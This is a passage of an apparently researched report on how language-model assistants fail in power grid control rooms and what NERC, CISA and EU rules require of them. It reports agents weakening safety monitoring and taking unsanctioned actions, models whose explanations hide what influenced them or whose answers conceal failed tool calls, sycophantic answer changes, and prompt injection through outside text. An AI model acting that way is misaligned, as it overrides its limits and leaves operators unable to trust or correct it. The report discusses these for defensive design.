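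Software can check every device, procedure and field name against the official lists and reject any that aren't there. This catches invented names, but not real names used in the wrong place, such as B21 in the Alder–Birch switching order.

### Wrong arithmetic and units

Suppose a 230-kilovolt line has a rating of 1,000 amperes and carries 300 MVA. In a three-phase system the rating in MVA is √3 × voltage × current, or 398 MVA, so the line is loaded to 75% of its rating. If a model leaves out the √3, it gets a rating of 230 MVA and reports a loading of 130%, so the operator sees an urgent overload that doesn't exist.

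A model can also miss a real overload by comparing real power in MW directly with a line rating in MVA. If the same line, rated at 398 MVA, carries 380 MW at a power factor of 0.9, its apparent power is 422 MVA, or 106% of the rating. The mistaken comparison gives 95%.

A language model produces digits the same way it produces words, and an error at one step carries into the next. Chowdhury and colleagues accepted any calculated operating value within 2% of the reference, but GPT-5.4 still failed 40% of the numerical questions. Finding violated limits was the hardest task for the ten models as a group, perhaps because it requires them to calculate values and compare them with the limits, both without error.

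The obvious remedy is to let ordinary code do the arithmetic and convert the units. *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* describes an offline assistant that runs simulation scripts and uses the model only to interpret the output. The paper reports that this effectively prevents invented numbers. Its evidence is a handful of demonstrations on a synthetic 40-node grid, so the larger tests on the Greek grid are stronger evidence for this approach.

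However, a solver can't make up for a poor choice of what to calculate. In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-5.4 place one to three small generators on a distribution feeder to reduce losses and keep voltages steady. A solver evaluated up to ten of the model's proposals for each of 40 feeders.

| Method | Best placement found | Average distance from the best result | Typical time |
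|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 seconds |
| With a solver, one round of proposals | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 seconds |
| With a solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% | 177 seconds |
| With a solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 seconds |
| Simple rule with the same solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.02 seconds |

Feedback clearly helped, but five rounds took more than seven minutes. The simple rule, which looked at demand and position along the feeder, found the best placement as often as GPT-5.4 did in two rounds. When the rule missed, its placements were much worse than the model's, so a planner with three minutes to spare has reason to prefer the model.

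Agents can also rank correct results in the wrong order. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents on three studies, and they did well overall. But in one study, the agents put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified none of the failures for which the optimiser found no feasible solution. An engineer would rank those failures first because they may lead to a blackout, which is worse than an expensive redispatch. Sonnet 4.6 also finished in the fewest steps, so a short run did not mean that the analysis was complete.

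A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat every failed calculation as proof that the grid will collapse. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the solver's logs and failure records with the results so that people can review them. If the model reports that a transfer is impossible, an operator can then check the log and may find that the solver only reached its limit of 30 attempts.

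### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing when the model says it doesn't know. Training a model to score well on these tests therefore rewards guessing.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, includes a measure of guessing called the "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partly correct answers. In October and November 2026, the rate across leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the firm covered in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

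A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partly correct answers.

| Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 600 | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| 4% | 600 | 16 | 384 | 3% |

The last column is closest to what an operator would experience. Both models have the same amount of knowledge, but more than a quarter of the answers one of them gives are wrong.

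These rates can change a lot between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rates also depend on who measures them and how. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. The large gap between 4.2% and 51% suggests that the two tests measure different things. A utility can't use a vendor's rate without knowing the test questions and the rate's denominator.

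The AA-Omniscience questions cover fields such as law, health and engineering, and the models answer from memory. Power system questions bring another difficulty, because the missing fact may be a measurement that nobody has supplied. One question by Chowdhury and colleagues describes a lossless line whose ends have voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 times nominal, and asks which way the real power flows. The power depends on this formula:

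P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin(δ₁ − δ₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, X is the line's reactance, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the phase angles at the two ends. The direction of real power flow depends on the angles, which the question doesn't give. A model that answers "from the higher voltage to the lower" has applied a rule that holds for direct current.

On the 21 questions that lacked essential information, the ten models gave the right response 41% of the time, compared with 78% on the 19 that could be answered. The models weren't told that they could abstain, so a clear instruction might improve the first figure. Too strong an instruction would also be a problem, because people will soon stop using an assistant that keeps refusing questions it could answer.

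Na Li, the engineer quoted by Harvard SEAS, wanted models to be able to add "I only have 50% certainty about this response". That label is useful only if about half of the answers that carry it are right, which a utility can check by keeping count. Having software list the inputs that each type of question needs is more reliable. For the direction of power flow, these would include either both phase angles or a direct measurement. If a required input is missing, the software can name it and withhold the answer.

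### Different answers to the same question

Two operators may ask the same question and get different lists of critical lines, because a program that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random. One different word early on can lead an agent to call a different tool. The gas plants' earlier agent, for instance, often retrieved different items when asked the same question again.

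A model's performance can also vary from one case to the next. Mylonas and colleagues ran their search for the worst double failures under eight operating conditions. The share that GPT-5.5 found had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 2 for the simple loading rule. Both methods faced the same conditions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the model's greater variation.

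A single test run therefore gives a rough estimate at best. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, setup and grid case only once, partly because the benchmark already cost about $978 in model fees. They caution that repeated runs might give different success rates.

Asking a model the same question three times and taking the majority answer helps if errors are independent. A model that is right 90% of the time would then be right 97% of the time. This doesn't help with a consistent error, such as a misread abbreviation, because all three answers will contain it. Developers can make the model's word choice less random, but rewording a question may still change the answer. For routine questions, a fixed plan removes most of the variation. For studies, the control room can save one checked result and share it with everyone on shift.

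### Details lost in long inputs

Leading models are now very good at finding a single item in a long text. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long input. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 96.3% on inputs up to twice as long. If an alarm record takes 25 tokens, 512,000 tokens would hold more than three hours of AEMO's records at their average rate.

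Control room questions often require comparing many items, and models get these wrong more often than questions about a single item. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about a synthetic archive of 761 devices, with hourly measurements over two years and nearly 25,000 reports. Models had at most 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question, and an answer counted only if every part was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74.2% across three types of question. It scored 85% and 89% on the two types about single devices, but 48.7% on questions that compared several. GLM-5.3 scored 97% on one of the single-device types and 13% on comparisons.

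Wang and colleagues conclude that many comparisons failed after the model had retrieved the evidence. Their main example is Kimi K3, which read 68% of the required evidence on average but answered only 2.7% of the comparison questions correctly. However, one missing device can spoil a whole comparison, so Kimi K3 may have had complete evidence for few of the questions. The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about changes over time is more convincing. It read 96% of the evidence but answered only half of the questions correctly, so it must have made most of those errors while calculating or writing the answer.

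Failed tool calls can also leave gaps in the evidence a model reads. On one type of question, 81% of Qwen3.8 Max's calls returned errors, and it read only 41% of the required evidence. All of its final answers still had the correct format, so an operator who saw only the answer would not know that most of the calls had failed.

An assistant may name "the most heavily loaded transformer" after reading only 31 of 40 transformers. It should say so in its answer, and display how many devices the question covered, how many it read and which calls failed. Software can also have the model or a script examine each device separately, then use ordinary code to compare the results.

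### Agreement with an operator's mistaken hypothesis

In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators suspected that the voltage disturbances came from another company's network. If they had asked an assistant "Which neighbour's fault is causing these dips?", the wording would have excluded their own lines. A model can easily answer such a question with a plausible list of neighbours.

Language models are more likely to agree with the user for two reasons. A question's wording makes some answers more likely than others, and part of a model's training rewards responses that people rate highly, which are often the ones that agree with them.

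Chowdhury and colleagues tested the first mechanism with 32 questions that contained a false premise. In one, a line to node 7 of a ten-node network has tripped, and an unreliable report suggests that the node is now cut off. The model has to work out how much temporary generation node 7 needs. If the node still has another connection to the grid, it needs none. A model that accepts the report calculates a figure in megawatts anyway, and the operator may spend ten minutes arranging unneeded generation. The ten models handled 55% of these false premises correctly.

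Pressure during a conversation can have a similar effect. In *SycEval*, published in 2025, Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 15% of cases, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The models dated from 2024 and the questions were not about power grids, so the rate for a current control room assistant could be quite different.

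The operator can recognise this failure when the assistant changes its answer after an objection that contains no new data. Neutral questions reduce the risk. For example, "Which lines have opened since 14:00?" doesn't favour any theory, and a query of breaker positions can answer it. An operator who has a theory can test the answer more fairly by asking again without mentioning the theory than by asking the assistant whether it is sure.

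### Instructions hidden in outside text

An outage-review assistant reads notes from other companies, and alarm and fault assistants may read vendor manuals, emails or customers' messages. The model receives this material as text, along with the operator's request and the developer's instructions. It can't reliably tell instructions from passages it should only read, so outside text can change what the assistant does.

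An assistant may follow an instruction in its source text that was meant for someone else. For example, a note might ask a planner to disregard an earlier version of a request, and the assistant then leaves that version out of a comparison. Someone can also plant instructions deliberately. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that identified data injection as a threat to language models in this field. Neither PS-HalluBench nor PowerBench tests for it, so their scores don't measure how well an assistant would resist it.

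Filters and warnings in the prompt help somewhat, but limiting what the assistant can do after it reads outside text is a more dependable defence. An assistant that reviews outage notes needs permission to flag requests but not to approve them. A separate component can extract a few expected fields, such as times and device names, and pass only those to the agent that has tools. Any action with consequences needs approval outside the chat, as on the Greek grid. The operator's main clue that outside text has misdirected the assistant is a tool call or a topic in the answer that is unrelated to the question.

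The same limits protect against agents that exceed their instructions without outside influence. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls "mission creep" common in GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Explanations and the people who read them

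When an operator asks why the assistant recommends a redispatch, the model generates an explanation that may describe how it arrived at the recommendation or may be a plausible justification written afterwards. In the planning study where agents ranked cost first because the prompt listed it first, an agent could have defended its ranking with good economic arguments without mentioning the order in the prompt.

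*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but an operator cannot tell from an explanation alone whether a newer model does better.

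*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants. Participants who saw an explanation relied more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A professional tone can persuade in the same way. Slavchev and colleagues gave the same simulation results to a small model before and after further training on a power engineering textbook. The original version listed the results mechanically, while the trained version wrote like an engineer and added remarks about losses and future uses. The developers count this as an improvement, and for a planning report it may be one. But both versions were given the same results, so the better prose was no evidence that those results were correct.

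There is less evidence about time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without advice from an AI tool. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct first judgement. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The tool analysed images and the experts weren't system operators, so the study is only weak evidence of what might happen in a control room.

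If an assistant makes 12 recommendations in the first hour of a storm and each takes three minutes to check, one operator would need 36 minutes to check them all, so some checks won't happen. It is better for software to do most of the checks and leave the operator a few quick ones, such as comparing an answer with the alarm, procedure or measurement behind it.

Claims that the grid is secure should face the strictest rule, because they give the operator a reason to stop looking. Mylonas and colleagues call an unsupported claim that a dangerous case is secure "false-safe". Their false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases that are missing from the agent's report or lack a supporting calculation. An agent that reports no dangerous cases scores 100%, however reassuring its text. The measure is fair only if the report has room for every dangerous case. Their pilot had 52 dangerous cases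 but limited each report to 20, so even a perfect agent would have scored 62%.

### Signs and checks

Few of these failures are obvious from the text of an answer. The signs below appear more often in the details around it, such as a missing source, an odd count or a time stamp.

| Failure | What the operator may see | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, wrong grid model or lost link (any software) | An old time stamp, or calculated flows that differ from SCADA | Software compares times and flows before it runs a study |
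| Invented device, procedure or field | A name that isn't on the diagram or in the document register | Software looks up every name in the official list |
| Real name, wrong device | A label that belongs to another line or bay | Software traces the circuit in the grid model |
| Wrong arithmetic or units | A loading that differs from the EMS, or a number without a unit | Ordinary code calculates, converts units and fills in the number |
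| Wrong priority | An expensive case listed above one with no feasible solution | A fixed rule puts infeasible and failed cases first |
| Guess | A definite answer with no source or measurement | Software withholds the answer if a required input is missing |
| Different answers to the same question | A colleague gets another list, or a new wording changes the result | A fixed plan, or one saved result for the whole shift |
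| Lost details | Fewer devices or records than the question covers | Software compares the counts and shows failed tool calls |
| Agreement with a mistaken theory | The answer changes after an objection without new data | A second request that leaves out the theory |
| Instructions in outside text | A tool call or topic unrelated to the question | A permission layer, with approval outside the chat |
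| Explanation that doesn't reflect how the answer arose | Good reasons but no records to open | The operator opens the cited records, or software repeats the calculation |
| False claim that the grid is secure | "No problems found" without a study result | Software requires a completed contingency analysis and shows what it covered |

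## What NERC standards and other rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk grid in the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of Baja California. None of its standards is specifically about AI assistants, but a utility that adopts an assistant still has to meet the standards that apply to the utility. Several of these affect what the assistant may do, where it can run and who can see its data.

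### How a standard becomes binding

NERC's rules were voluntary until the 2003 blackout led the US Congress to make them mandatory in a 2005 law, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. A drafting team proposes a standard, utilities and other interested parties comment and vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it. It becomes binding in the United States once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves it. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to deal with a problem, but it doesn't write standards.

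Each standard names the kinds of organisation it covers, such as transmission operators or reliability coordinators. In April 2024 NERC had more than 1,800 registered organisations and more than 100 standards, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its submission to the US Department of Energy about AI. Six regional bodies monitor compliance. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

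These duties fall on the registered organisation, whatever software it uses. If an assistant fails to report an overload and the utility breaks a standard as a result, the utility is responsible for the violation, not the vendor. Vendors are usually not registered, so a utility can hold them responsible only through its contract.

Section 215 excludes equipment used for local distribution, which state regulators oversee. NERC's standards therefore mostly don't apply to an assistant that sorts customers' outage messages or restores supply on a neighbourhood line, even if it makes the same kinds of error as one in a transmission control room.

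### AI assistants and "computational loads"

NERC is drafting rules that concern AI, but they treat AI data centres as large electricity customers. PJM (2026) quotes the definition of a "computational load site", which covers buildings that mainly house computing equipment, including equipment for training and running AI. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft rules would cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a proposal on these loads to FERC in November.

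This work addresses the concern that a large data centre can cut its demand within seconds and disturb the grid. A control room would need to know about that, but the rules would apply equally to a cryptocurrency mine. They do not address whether a language model's advice to a system operator is correct. A data centre hosting a utility's assistant could come under the new rules because of its size, but the rules would not cover the assistant itself.

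No current NERC drafting project appears to address language model assistants. In *Reliability Compliance Update*, Mali and Davis (2026) listed the projects open for voting or comment in July. These concerned solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through power electronics. The project most likely to affect assistants is about cloud services.

### Who decides and who speaks

TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by giving operating instructions to others. Recipients must comply unless they physically can't or the instruction would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. IRO-001 gives reliability coordinators a similar duty over their wider regions.

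NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the bulk grid. A discussion of options doesn't count, so an assistant that recommends moving 40 MW from one power station to another has not given an instruction. The system operator gives the instruction when telephoning the power station, and is responsible for it. If an AI agent made the call instead, its command would fit the definition poorly, because the agent isn't personnel.

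COM-002 governs how people give operating instructions aloud, including the repeat-back used for switching orders. If an assistant drafts "Open breaker A10 at Alder", the system operator can read it out and complete the exchange as usual.

PER-003 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time desks with certified system operators. Software can't hold the certificate, so a utility can't leave a desk to an agent overnight. But the standard doesn't govern how much of the thinking the operator does, so a certified person could approve everything the agent proposes and still comply.

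### Assessments and alarms

TOP-001 and IRO-008 require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to complete a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. The assessment must cover present conditions and what would happen after a possible failure, using inputs such as demand, generation, outages and equipment ratings. In most control rooms, the state estimator and contingency analysis produce it automatically every few minutes.

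Suppose the last good assessment finished at 14:00 and the state estimator fails at 14:05. The transmission operator has until 14:30 to complete another assessment by some means. NERC's definition allows a third party to provide it, so the reliability coordinator's study may count. An assistant that keeps describing the 14:00 results would sound just as confident at 14:40, when the utility would already be in violation without a new assessment. The definition does not prevent a language model from starting the calculation or explaining it, as long as the calculation is done and covers the required inputs.

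TOP-010 (for transmission operators and balancing authorities) and IRO-018 (for reliability coordinators) require organisations to have criteria for judging whether their real-time data are good enough, a way to show the quality to the system operator and a plan for dealing with problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must do the same for the analysis behind each assessment. If an assistant leaves out the quality flags, the operator may not know that the data or analysis is poor.

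The same two standards require a monitor that notifies system operators when the alarm processor fails, and under NERC's guidance the monitor must not fail along with the processor. No such monitor existed in Ohio in 2003. NERC wrote the requirement for conventional alarm software, and whether it also covers a language model that ranks that software's alarms is unclear. If operators have stopped reading the original list, the purpose of the rule suggests that the model needs a monitor too, although that monitor would not detect an alarm the model had omitted.

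### Training and restoration

PER-005 requires each utility to list its own real-time tasks on which reliability depends and to train people to do them. The utility must verify at least once that each person can do each task they are assigned. When a task is added or changed, the utility has six months to check everyone again.

An assistant may well change a task in this sense. If operators used to diagnose line faults from relay messages and now review a language model's diagnosis, their work is different and requires different skills. A utility that treats the assistant as just another screen might never check whether its operators can spot a wrong diagnosis.

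The requirement to check operators "at least once" leaves a larger gap. An operator who passed the check in 2022 and has used an assistant since 2026 doesn't have to show again that they can diagnose a fault without it, unless the utility decides the task has changed. Utilities whose grids have the most critical limits must also provide emergency training on a simulator. They may switch off the assistant during that training, but PER-005 doesn't require it.

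EOP-005 requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan that its reliability coordinator has approved. At least every five years, the transmission operator must verify through simulation, testing or analysis of real events that the plan would work. System operators must have the plan available in the control room, so an assistant can't be the only way to reach it. If the assistant proposes a sequence that isn't in the plan, nobody has verified that sequence, and there is little time to do so during a black start.

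### The 15-minute test

NERC's cyber security rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, apply most directly to "BES Cyber Assets", where BES stands for Bulk Electric System. A device is a BES Cyber Asset if having it unavailable, degraded or misused when it should work would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment or systems on which the bulk grid depends.

The 15 minutes begin when the device fails to do its job or does it wrongly, even if an attacker broke in months earlier. If malicious code sits unnoticed in a server from January and opens a breaker in July, the 15 minutes begin in July. A utility also can't exempt a device because it has a backup, since an attack that disables one copy may disable the other.

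NERC has not published rulings on language models, so the results below apply the definition to typical cases.

| Assistant | What could happen within 15 minutes of a failure or misuse | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure search | The operator opens the document another way, or notices that the passage is wrong | Not a BES Cyber Asset |
| Alarm ranker that reorders the full list | The operator may read an urgent alarm late | Arguable |
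| Alarm ranker that hides alarms | The operator may never see an overload that has to be relieved in minutes | Probably a BES Cyber Asset |
| Agent that can send commands | A breaker may open within seconds | BES Cyber Asset |

The procedure search is an easy case only while operators can find the procedures without it. If a utility withdrew the ordinary copies of its emergency procedures, leaving the assistant as the only way to find them, a failure of the assistant during an overload could quickly cause harm. A wrong passage could do the same if the operator had no time to check it against the document.

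The alarm ranker is the hardest to classify. In the earlier example, two lines rated at 100 MW carried 120 MW, which they could withstand for 15 minutes. If the ranker hid the overload alarm at 14:02, one of the lines might trip at 14:17, exactly on the limit. A utility could argue that the ranker just passes the test. An auditor could answer that the overload was already harming the line before it tripped, or point to another line that can withstand an overload for only ten minutes. The auditor seems to have the better argument, because a utility has to consider all the ways the tool might fail.

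A tool's status can change without any change to the tool, so a utility needs to look at how operators use it as well as at its design. For example, a ranker that only reorders alarms leaves the complete list on the screen. In the first month, the utility can convincingly say that the EMS is still the real alarm system and the ranker is an extra. After a year, operators may look only at the top ten alarms. If they do, the full list has become the kind of backup that the test disregards.

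The test still applies to an agent whose actions need human approval, because it covers misuse, and an intruder who controls the agent's account might bypass the approval screen. Agents can also exceed their instructions without an intruder. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Those runs gave agents hacking tasks, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent that redispatches power stations would exceed its instructions, but the results are a reason to include the agent's permissions in the assessment.

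An outage-review assistant that studies requests a day or more ahead works on a timescale far longer than the 15-minute limit. This may help explain why outage review came into daily use before the other roles.

Under CIP-002, a utility groups its BES Cyber Assets into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The main systems in a reliability coordinator's control centre are high impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, the utility must control physical and electronic access, track security patches, log events, prepare for incidents and record the configuration. Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements.

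A device that fails the test can still fall under the rules. If a tool for searching procedures runs on the same protected network as the EMS, many of the same requirements apply to its server, because an intruder could use the server to reach the EMS. A utility can avoid these requirements by copying the procedures to a separate network and running the search there.

### Access to grid information

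A procedure search tool that never connects to the EMS may still contain sensitive documents. CIP-011 requires utilities to identify and protect "BES Cyber System Information", information that could help someone gain access to or threaten a protected system. CIP-004 controls who can use it. According to Mejia in *Grid Transformation*, these are the two standards that apply when a utility keeps such information in the cloud.

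The term usually covers a list of the EMS servers' network addresses but not the rating of the Alder–Birch line, which describes the grid rather than the computers that control it. Detailed grid models may still be confidential under FERC's rules on critical infrastructure information or under agreements between utilities, so a developer can't assume that information outside CIP can be shared freely.

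Retrieval makes copies of documents, which complicates access control. Suppose an engineer moves to another department and the utility removes their access to a folder of network diagrams. CIP-004 would require that removal by the end of the next day if the engineer left the company. The assistant's search index still holds a copy of the diagrams. If the index doesn't check the user's current permissions, the engineer can ask the assistant for the EMS network layout and get it. Saved conversations create another copy, which may outlast both the document and the employee's access to it.

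The index therefore needs to apply the original documents' permissions to every query. It is safer to leave protected information out of the index, and a procedure search for system operators rarely needs the network addresses of servers.

### Cloud hosting

Keeping protected information in the cloud has been easier since January 2024, when a revision of CIP-004 removed three requirements that had unintentionally prevented it, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. The change does not extend to running a protected control system in the cloud.

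The CIP standards are written for devices that a utility can identify, keep in a locked room and protect by controlling the network around them. A hosted language model may run on a different machine for each question, in a building that the utility never visits. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, concludes that device-based standards can't be applied to cloud services. He is on the NERC team that is drafting new standards, but his slides give his own views.

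The practical obstacle to putting high- and medium-impact systems in the cloud is proving compliance. According to Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements apply to these systems, and cloud providers can't prove compliance with all of them. A provider might have excellent security and still be unable to show an auditor which employees had access to the machine that processed a utility's alarms. Low-impact control centres could operate in the cloud today, according to the same article, but its author knew of few examples and blamed a lack of guidance.

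The 15-minute test therefore largely determines where a language model assistant can run. A utility can consider a hosted model for searching public procedures or reviewing outages, subject to the rules on information. An alarm ranker that hides alarms, or an agent that can operate breakers, has to run on equipment the utility controls. This limits how much a utility can benefit from the most capable models in tasks where errors have the fastest consequences.

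NERC's drafting team is trying to remove this obstacle. It spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but gave up because too many standards would have had to change. It then proposed a parallel set numbered from 100, in which CIP-102 would be the counterpart of CIP-002. A utility would have to use the new standards for any system with cloud components, and could use either set for its other systems.

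The new standards would set objectives instead of prescribing controls. The utility would write a security plan for each system and then show that it follows the plan. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) points out that this flexibility would leave utilities less certain about what counts as compliance, and that the provider would hold much of the proof. The law firm therefore expects contract terms on audits, record-keeping, incidents, subcontractors and changes to the service to matter more.

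The draft standards are not binding yet. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that four drafts were open for informal comment until 21 August 2026, with formal votes expected later in the year. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target for completing the project. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and utilities would need time to prepare.

Related work suggests that this could take longer than planned. Eleven revised CIP standards that accommodate virtualisation (running several simulated computers on one machine) take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). The project that produced them began in 2016. Utilities may adopt them early, which could help those that want to run an assistant in a virtual machine on their own servers.

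### Updates that the baseline doesn't show

CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline, a record of how each high- or medium-impact system is configured. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility has to authorise any change to these items, check that it doesn't weaken the security controls and update the record.

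Suppose a utility's control room software sends alarms to a supplier's language model and displays the ranked list it returns. The supplier replaces the model overnight, and the next day the list ranks the loss of data from a substation 30th, where the old model would have ranked it third. The utility's baseline has not changed, because its servers run the same software versions with the same ports and patches, so nobody files a change request. The first sign of the update may come when an operator wonders why no data is arriving from the substation.

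Ampyx Cyber, a security consultancy, describes this problem and two similar ones. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years ago, or an employee may connect an approved assistant to a new data source. In each case the assistant can behave differently or reach more information without any entry in the utility's change process.

Even a model change that enters the process may not be checked for its effect on the model's advice. CIP-010 requires a check that security controls still work after a change, and an updated model can pass it but rank alarms worse than before. The CIP standards exist to keep attackers out of control systems, not to judge whether advice is correct. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* similarly says that the standards were written without considering software that learns or that its maker updates frequently.

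TOP-001 requires transmission operators to give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring tools, so that, for example, nobody takes down the state estimator during a storm. A supplier that replaces the assistant's model without notice takes this decision away from the system operators. Whether or not an auditor would count the assistant as a monitoring tool, the utility can write the same right into its contract by requiring the supplier to keep a fixed version available, give notice before retiring it and let the control room choose the day of the change.

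The utility can also extend its own baseline to cover the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the assistant's permissions, and the date of the search index. For a local model, a program can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file every night and compare it with the approved one. With a hosted model, the utility can't do this and must rely on the supplier to report which version answered, but it can send the model the same test alarms every morning and investigate if the ranking changes.

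Ampyx Cyber recommends starting with an inventory of every AI tool in use, including those outside the CIP rules. This is sensible because a utility can't approve changes to a tool it doesn't know it has.

### What NERC has published about AI

NERC's April 2024 submission was optimistic about AI. It listed fault diagnosis, restoration and voltage control as possible uses, and suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt this suggestion, because the less experienced operators would have to notice the tools' mistakes. The list of uses is also weak evidence of what works. NERC called it a preliminary view and took it from public material that included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text.

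In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on the benefits and risks of using AI and machine learning in real-time operations, including in control rooms. It is the closest thing NERC has to guidance on language model assistants, though it covers machine learning in general. Like other white papers, it creates no obligations for utilities.

NERC has since treated AI mainly as a security risk. In July 2025 it asked the industry to rank 34 risks, including attacks on AI tools. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) gives the example of poisoned training data that make an automatic voltage system adjust transformers back and forth until customers lose power. In the results that Buchanan (2026) presented in *CIP Roadmap*, the AI risk ranked 18th, supply chain attacks ranked first, and compromised cloud services ranked eighth.

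The ranking deserves little weight. Only 88 organisations or people responded, 43 responses indicated fatigue with the length of the list, and the scores were close together. The survey also defined the risk as a deliberate attack, which excludes the more ordinary danger of an operator acting on a plausible wrong answer from an assistant nobody has tampered with.

In January, NERC (2026) published a roadmap for future cyber security rules, which draws on the survey. The roadmap recommends stronger login checks, better protection of data sent over public networks and higher priority for the cloud project. It mentions AI as one of the areas where grid organisations increasingly use cloud services, but makes no recommendation about AI itself.

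NERC may not need a separate standard for assistants. Existing standards already make the utility responsible for real-time assessments, instructions and trained staff, and a standard about language models could be out of date before FERC approved it. But several of these duties don't fully cover the new failures. Utilities have to detect when an alarm program stops, but not when it omits an alarm, and they have to record software versions, but not the version of a supplier's model. NERC could close both gaps with small revisions or guidance to auditors, which would take less time than a new standard.

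### CISA's guidance and the EU AI Act

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) lists the guidance's four principles. The first two are understanding AI and considering whether to use it at all, and the other two cover governance and the safety and security practices around the system.

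The guidance is voluntary, but it is more specific about language models than anything in NERC's standards. It advises against letting them make safety decisions in these environments. It also prefers designs in which the control system sends data out to the AI tool, so that the tool has no permanent way in. For an alarm assistant, the EMS could send a copy of each alarm through a one-way link to a separate server. An intruder who took over the assistant could then falsify its summaries but couldn't use it to operate a breaker. An agent that sends commands can't have this protection because it needs a path back into the control system.

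The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and security. A grid operator that uses such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

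Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, and its introduction describes systems that directly protect infrastructure. A procedure search would rarely qualify, but an agent that relieves overloads by operating breakers might well. The alarm ranker is again in between. Its supplier would probably try to use the Act's exception for some systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task, arguing that the operator still decides. That argument is weaker if the ranker hides alarms, because the operator can't decide how to respond to an overload they don't see.

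The Act explicitly addresses automation bias, which NERC's standards leave out. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias. This design requirement doesn't guarantee that a tired operator will keep checking recommendations through a night shift.

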